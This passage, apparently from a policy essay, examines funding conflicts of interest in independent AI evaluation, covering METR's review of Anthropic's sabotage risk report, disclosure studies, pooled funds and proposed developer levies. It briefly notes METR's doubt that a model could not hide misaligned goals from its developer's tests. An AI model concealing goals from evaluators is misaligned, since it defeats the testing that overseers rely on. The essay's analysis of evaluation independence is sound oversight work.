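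Evaluators with ties to developers have published unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But it was unconvinced by Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

METR, which uses free tokens from Anthropic, also publicly objected to how the company had used a survey of its own staff. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. At first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, and METR warned that being questioned again might have pressured them to give a reassuring answer.

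Apollo Research's joint study of o3's training was also unflattering to OpenAI. Such cases show that ties don't prevent criticism, but don't rule out a smaller bias. In the example based on Lundh and colleagues' ratio, 33 out of 100 sponsored studies would still reach an unfavourable conclusion, so people defending the sponsors could cite many of them.

The usual remedy is to disclose the tie so that readers can discount the finding, but they have to know by how much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Professional evaluators may react differently because they have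 reputations to protect. Disclosure would still have helped in the FrontierMath case, where contributors could have acted on it, but it can't replace rules that remove the tie.

If researchers refused all support from developers, little research on unreleased models would remain. Refusing only money would do much less harm to research on closed models. METR takes no fee and could pay for a good deal of its own computing. Academics would lose more, because even the $1,000 in credits that OpenAI offers may be more than they can spend on a project, but somebody other than the developer could fund them.

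### Could pooled funds replace developers' money?

In a pooled fund, many donors pay in and someone else decides who gets the money, so no donor can reward or punish a particular evaluator. Several such funds exist, but developers pay into some of them.

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors (the McGovern and Packard foundations, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt). The companies created it through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to support independent research, including new ways to evaluate models. A grant from the fund doesn't tie a researcher to one company, but a finding that embarrassed all four companies could make them less willing to contribute again.

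The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project's backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Putting a government body in charge creates more distance between the companies and the researchers. But the government can have its own reasons to avoid offending a developer, and its budget can change after an election.

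METR also receives money from pooled philanthropic funds, such as those run by Longview Philanthropy and the German charity Effektiv Spenden. The Audacious Project, based at TED, raised about $38 million in 2024 for work by METR and the research organisation RAND. Money from these sources does not come directly from the companies under study, but the donors could still have a financial stake in them. If most of it came from early investors in Anthropic, for example, sending it through a fund would remove little of the conflict of interest.

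The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describes a weaker safeguard on its *Transparency and Governance* page. It treats its main corporate funding as general support, not tied to any project, to limit companies' influence over its agenda. A company therefore can't fund one study and refuse to fund another, but it can still stop giving altogether.

Only a compulsory payment removes the threat that a company will withhold money from work it dislikes. Italy requires drug companies to pay 5% of their promotional spending into a fund at the national medicines agency, which has used part of the money for independent clinical research since 2005. In the US, listed companies must pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors.

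A similar levy on AI developers could pay for the computing and salaries of evaluators chosen by an independent committee. It would most help university groups, which could buy the same access as paying customers instead of asking for credits. It would also ease the problem of payment for assessments, because evaluators could charge a fair price without negotiating it with the company they were about to judge. But a levy would not give anyone access to an unreleased model unless the same law also required that access. It would also not address friendships or the hope of a job at the company, so evaluators would still need waiting periods and recusals.
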